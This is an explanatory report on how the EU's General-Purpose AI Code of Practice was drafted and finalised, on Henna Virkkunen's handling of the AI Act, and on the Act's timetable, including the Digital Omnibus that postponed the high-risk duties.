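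The second draft would give the AI Office and national authorities more information about training data, including how a company had acquired the rights to data it reused and which firms had managed the people who labelled it. Companies building on a model would no longer see what share of the data came from each source, as that information was now only for the authorities.

### A comment period over Christmas

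Participants had 27 days to comment on the second draft, against 14 for the first, but the period ran over Christmas and New Year, from 19 December to 15 January. MLex's *AI developers to see second EU code of practice draft before 2025* predicted that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would spend the holidays on the draft. In SEEDIG's *Special Christmas deal*, Dusan Stojicevic of the South Eastern European internet governance forum pointed out that the Orthodox holidays fall in January and asked for an extension until at least the end of the month. Members of the working groups on governance and copyright also had to submit written comments before they could question the chairs, because those groups met on 16 and 17 January.

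Stojicevic also objected to the substance. He thought contractual assurances about third-party datasets should be enough, and that the paperwork would drive start-ups out of Europe. But he also warned that exempting small companies would create a loophole, since 99% of European companies are small and a model's danger does not depend on the size of its developer. That warning is right in principle, but hardly any of those companies train general-purpose models, and most of the exemptions were from paperwork.

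Caroli, who had thought the first draft balanced, found the second both softer and more prescriptive. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, she called the new limits on outside testing probably the most notable concession to industry. She added that groups worried about long-term risks still wanted compulsory testing, and that even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed with them. Among the stricter parts, she singled out a rule that providers make their business customers test models to the providers' own standard, which looked to her like a new obligation for companies that the Act requires only to share information. She also warned that a Code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy, because companies were free not to sign it.

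Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that some large providers were already saying they would not sign the Code as it stood in the second draft. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wanted the Code to explain the Act without adding to it.

Many civil-society groups had the opposite complaint. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements instead. It also wanted large-scale violations of fundamental rights on the list of systemic risks. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised the risk section for leaving room for subjective judgement, for example on large-scale manipulation. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, saw a significant improvement on the first draft but still found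 the rules on deployment decisions unclear. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, likewise judged the draft "better, but not there yet" in its *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

Benifei told Parliament's internal market committee on 17 February that he still had "serious concerns". According to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align with AI Act requirements*, these were about the transparency of training data and how much of the information would reach companies building on the models. The second concern had some basis, since the chairs had just reduced what those companies would receive.

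### The third draft and the negotiators' protest

The chairs had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. It had 18 commitments, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The chairs had dropped the KPIs, and they wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that participants should not expect any in the final version. They also replaced the rule on overfitting after large providers argued that the term was vague and that models need some overfitting to work well. Companies would instead try to stop models from memorising and reproducing protected works, which was the rightsholders' concern.

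The biggest dispute was over risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the optional one, which already included privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) objected that the Act's preamble names both risks as examples of systemic risk. Hugging Face again criticised the choice of risks, and thought less transparency would hurt smaller companies.

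Later in March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible for it. They included Benifei, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak from Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the member states during Spain's presidency. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret the law through a Code of Practice, and asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did so.

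The dispute was over the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition names fundamental rights, which supports the negotiators' position. But it also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants, so on a strict reading this kind of discrimination is not a systemic risk. The negotiators replied that the chairs had confused which models the stricter rules cover with which risks providers must assess. In their view, capabilities help to decide whether a model is covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess all the serious risks it poses. Their reading fits the Act's purpose better, though the chairs' reading is closer to the wording.

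The final Code is a compromise that brings rights back into the compulsory process. As ALLAI explains, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they draw up their list of systemic risks. However, a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind, and discrimination is still not among the four risks that need particular attention in every case.

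### The final Code and its signatories

The chairs published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect. It has three chapters and 12 commitments, ten of them on safety and security. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* found the transparency chapter more cautious than before and the copyright chapter firmer, with definite commitments instead of "best efforts". The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

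The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, still complained of a "disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions on General-Purpose AI Models Nears* (2025). Most of the leading Western developers signed the code anyway. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

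Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. All of them still have to comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market.

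The signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, where they still discuss some ideas from 2024. Under both drafts, companies were to estimate when they would build models that reached each level of risk. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the taskforce discussed how providers should make such forecasts at its third meeting.

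### What survived of outside assessment

The rule on outside testing changed with every draft. In November 2024 the chairs wanted outside testing before any release of a model with systemic risk, and in December they limited it to two cases. The third draft narrowed the rule again and allowed a grace period until November 2025, according to a LexisNexis summary from March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice with streamlined risk measures* that by June the chairs still kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which a company could use its own team.

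Under the final Code, independent evaluators must test a model before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already met certain safety conditions, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

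Both exceptions come from the December draft. The chairs dropped the separate requirement to bring in outsiders when a company lacks expertise, but they made outside testing the default, as it had been in November. A company that builds a model clearly more dangerous than any on the market must therefore look for outside testers, but it can still release the model if it finds none and judges the risk acceptable.

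## Henna Virkkunen, the new Commission and the timetable for applying the Act

On 1 December 2024, while the chairs were revising the first draft, Henna Virkkunen took charge of the AI Act as the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. She was a centre-right Finnish politician who had worked as a journalist, held several posts in the Finnish government and spent ten years in the European Parliament. "Tech sovereignty" means Europe's ability to supply its own critical technology. By her figures, 80% of the technology Europe used came from outside the EU.

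Virkkunen's digital duties resembled those of Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton in the previous Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty*. She also had to guide work on borders, migration, defence and the rule of law, so the AI Act was a small part of her job.

### From nomination to office

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sent Virkkunen her mission letter on 17 September, the day after Breton resigned. In it, she asked for "timely and predictable implementation" of the EU's digital laws, with priority for guidance and technical standards (European Commission, 2024). Virkkunen was to assess within a year whether these laws suited small companies and "small midcaps", which are slightly larger. All commissioners also had to help cut companies' reporting duties by at least 25%, and by 35% for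 small and medium-sized ones.

Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness* reports that Parliament published Virkkunen's written answers to its committees on 23 October. Parliament questioned her for three hours on 12 November, but the committees delayed their verdict on her and the other vice-presidents heard that day because the political groups were still bargaining. On 20 November, group representatives speaking for at least two-thirds of the members of the two lead committees found her qualified, according to the committee chairs, Budka and Cavazzini (2024).

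Parliament approved the whole Commission on 27 November by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions. The 54% support was the lowest among the votes since 1995 listed in the European Parliament's *Parliament approves the "von der Leyen II" Commission* (2024). Von der Leyen's first Commission had received 65% in 2019. Members could not vote on individual commissioners, so the result does not measure support for Virkkunen.

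### What she said about AI

At her confirmation hearing, Virkkunen promised to ensure that the AI Act was "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation" (European Parliament, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen*, verbatim report, 2024). She defended the Act's risk-based approach, saying that most uses of AI posed no risk, but systems that helped to decide who got a job, a university place or a bank loan had to meet higher standards.

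Virkkunen was more specific about technical standards in her written answers, *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate Henna Virkkunen*. She wrote that companies would need standards to comply with the Act and that there was "no time to lose" in setting them. She would look at how the Commission could deliver them, "preferably within the existing standardisation system". This wording allowed for the possibility that the Commission would write specifications itself, which the Act permits if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

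Virkkunen mentioned the Code of Practice in only one sentence, in an answer about copyright, where she noted that leading academics were chairing the work. Nobody mentioned it at her hearing, two days before the first draft came out, and the only code of practice she referred to there was the one on disinformation. The MEPs were as much to blame for this as she was. Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak had both signed the July letter urging the AI Office to involve civil society in the drafting, but neither raised the Code when they questioned her that evening.

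On copyright, Virkkunen said that AI companies had to respect rightsholders' opt-outs and that nobody should build a business on other people's work without paying them. The second principle goes further than EU law, which generally lets companies mine lawfully accessible works without payment unless the rightsholder has opted out. She wanted to encourage licensing and pointed to the review of the Copyright Directive due in 2026.

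Virkkunen had more to say about building up European AI. Her first project was the AI Factories, centres that give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers for training models. She aimed to launch at least five within 100 days, and told MEPs that seven proposals, involving 15 countries, had arrived the week before. On 10 December, nine days after she took office, the EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, selected seven sites. If selecting a site counts as launching it, she met her target easily, though most of the preparation was done before her term began.

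The second project was a Cloud and AI Development Act. Virkkunen wrote that only 8% of EU businesses used AI and 33% used cloud computing, and that Europe had a third as many data centres as the United States. The law would promote energy-efficient computing, favour large investments that were the first of their kind in Europe, and make cloud services more secure. It took longer than the factories. The Commission released a first draft on 3 June 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU Launches AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

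Virkkunen promised to start simplifying EU digital law on her first day by asking her staff for a list of every reporting duty it contained. After a year, she would bring Parliament a "fitness check", a review of how well the rules worked together. She also proposed a "business wallet", through which a company could answer all official requests for information. She named telecoms and cybersecurity as the areas with the best early chances to simplify.

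### How MEPs and industry reacted

Hahn told Virkkunen that she had been "very vague" about which rules she would cut. Hahn also asked how she would make up for weaknesses in the AI Act's text and make it easier for companies to comply. Virkkunen replied with the list, the fitness check and the wallet, none of which were specific to AI. Hahn called the answer "very helpful" but asked again whether the Commission would drop two rules for each new one, and Virkkunen still did not reply.

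Members from other groups also wanted more detail. Matthias Ecke, a German Social Democrat, asked what Virkkunen would achieve by 2029 beyond "some act and some strategy and some plan". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, asked whether governments might use the Act's national security exemption to get around its protections against facial recognition, and whether she would use competition law to stop the makers of large models from stifling smaller rivals. Virkkunen answered the first question by saying she would monitor developments closely, and did not respond to the second.

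Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* reported that Virkkunen had made a good impression on her former colleagues but had offered more of an overall vision than a detailed programme. The point about detail is fair for the AI Act but less so for the AI Factories, for which she gave a number and a deadline.

Industry was happier with Virkkunen. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, gave her a "thumbs up" and welcomed her remark that most uses of AI carry no risk. Its headline had her saying that an "Act" is not the answer to everything. She said something close to this, but then defended new acts as a way of bringing researchers, companies and governments together. DIGITALEUROPE's one complaint was that she was planning more rules on data and AI. It asked for the AI Act to be implemented properly, without additions such as the AI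 liability directive then under discussion, but did not ask for a delay. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive.

### The timetable

When Virkkunen took office, the Act had been in force for four months, but companies had no obligations under it yet. The first rules, which would apply from 2 February 2025, were bans on practices such as social scoring, harmful manipulation and building facial-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet. The duties for general-purpose models would follow on 2 August 2025.

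Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, including those for "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. Companies that make these systems would have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The rules for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

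| Step | Date in December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Countries name fundamental-rights authorities | 2 November 2024 | Several were late |
| Bans begin | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| Code of Practice is ready | 2 May 2025 | Ten weeks late |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | On time |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
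| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | Still to come |

### Naming the fundamental-rights authorities

By 2 November 2024, each country had to name the public bodies protecting fundamental rights that would gain new powers under the Act. If a high-risk system may have violated someone's rights, these bodies can demand the documentation its developer must keep. An equality body could, for example, ask for the test results of a recruitment system that seemed to reject older applicants.

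The newsletter summaries at My Podcast Data list the nine bodies Ireland named: the electoral commission, the media regulator, the Data Protection Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, the Human Rights and Equality Commission, the general Ombudsman, and the ombudsmen for children and for the defence forces. The range shows that the government expected high-risk AI to affect many parts of public life.

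Other countries were slower to name their fundamental rights authorities. On 13 November, the Commission said that more than half of countries had notified it and blamed internal procedures for the delays (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Several EU countries missed deadline to set up AI fundamental rights supervisors*). Italy was among those that missed the deadline (Paolucci, *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*). The delay did little harm in practice, because companies will not have to keep most of the documents concerned until the high-risk duties begin, now due in December 2027.

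### Guidelines on the bans

The February deadline was more urgent because the bans are broadly worded and companies needed to know what they covered. On 13 November, the AI Office opened a consultation on two sets of guidelines, on the bans and on the definition of an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition* (2024). The definition determines whether the Act applies to a piece of software.

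The consultation was open to businesses, public authorities, academics, trade unions, civil society and the general public. The Central Bank of Ireland (2024) encouraged financial firms to take part. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2024) pressed for prohibitions in its submission of 9 December. The consultation closed on 11 December, leaving the AI Office less than eight weeks, including Christmas, to finish the guidelines before the bans took effect.

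The Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began, and those on the definition of an AI system on 6 February. The delay had little effect on penalties, because the rules on fines for breaking the bans did not apply until August 2025. The guidelines contain many worked examples. A call centre, for instance, may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, but this ban does not stop it from doing the same to its customers. The Commission excluded basic data processing and some simple forms of prediction from the definition.

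### Who would watch and enforce

Parliament set up a group to monitor how the Commission applied the Act. Brando Benifei had announced the plan in July 2024, when MEPs were already uneasy about the Commission's approach. In October, Parliament chose him and McNamara to lead the group. Its members came from the internal market and civil liberties committees. It could question officials and the Code's drafters but had no power over either. At her hearing, Virkkunen promised to work closely with both committees.

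She also said that the AI Office had 70 staff and was due to grow to 130 in 2025. The Commission had about 100 people enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and planned to double that number. Not all of the AI Office's staff would supervise models, because the office also promotes AI research and use. In June 2024 it had advertised for experts on loan from national governments, who could work on innovation, supervision or enforcement.

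A scientific panel of independent experts was to advise the AI Office. The Commission took comments on draft rules for the panel from 18 October to 15 November 2024. The draft covered who could join and how the panel would issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk (Bertuzzi, *Draft rules for scientific experts to advise on AI rules' enforcement*, 2024). An alert can lead the Commission to investigate the model. The final rules, published in March 2025, changed how the panel would work and how much support it would give national authorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

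The panel itself took much longer to set up. In June 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places, each for a renewable 24-month term, according to its *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act Enforcement Bodies Now Staffed* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. They include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. By then the duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months without the experts meant to warn about dangerous ones. But the panel was in place two months before the Commission gained its full powers to act on such warnings.

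Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from a provider and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, including through access to its source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any such fine.

Early enforcement is also limited because providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. These models include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

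### The postponement

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to amend the Act, on 19 November 2025, near the end of Virkkunen's first year in office. Two days earlier, The EU AI Act Newsletter had predicted a year-long delay to key parts of the law. The main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing the technical standards for high-risk systems.

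Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun some months after the standards or similar guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The adopted law fixes those two dates as the start. This gives companies 16 more months for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 12 more for AI in regulated products. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first of the old deadlines. It also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

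Virkkunen announced none of this in 2024. She promised swift implementation, called the Act a good basis for using AI in public services, and looked first to telecoms and cybersecurity for rules to simplify. She said that many digital laws would come up for review during her term and that some might be too detailed, but the reviews she named in her written answers were of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The first full review of the AI Act was not due until 2029.

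Virkkunen and von der Leyen had announced the process that led to the postponement. The mission letter called for a check within a year on whether digital law suited smaller companies, and Virkkunen promised Parliament a fitness check on the same schedule. The Omnibus came on that schedule and extended some of the Act's easier terms for small companies to small midcaps, which the letter had named. A reader of the two documents in 2024 could reasonably have expected amendments of this kind.

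Virkkunen's warning that there was no time to lose on standards was the clearest hint of a delay, because it suggested that they might not be ready by August 2026. She did not say whether, in that case, she would have the Commission write its own specifications, let the duties begin without standards, or ask for more time. Her promise of "timely and predictable" implementation suggested one of the first two.

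A delay can be defended as the more predictable choice, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. But from November 2025 until late July 2026, a company selling recruitment software had to prepare for a deadline that the Commission wanted to move, without knowing whether the change would become law in time.
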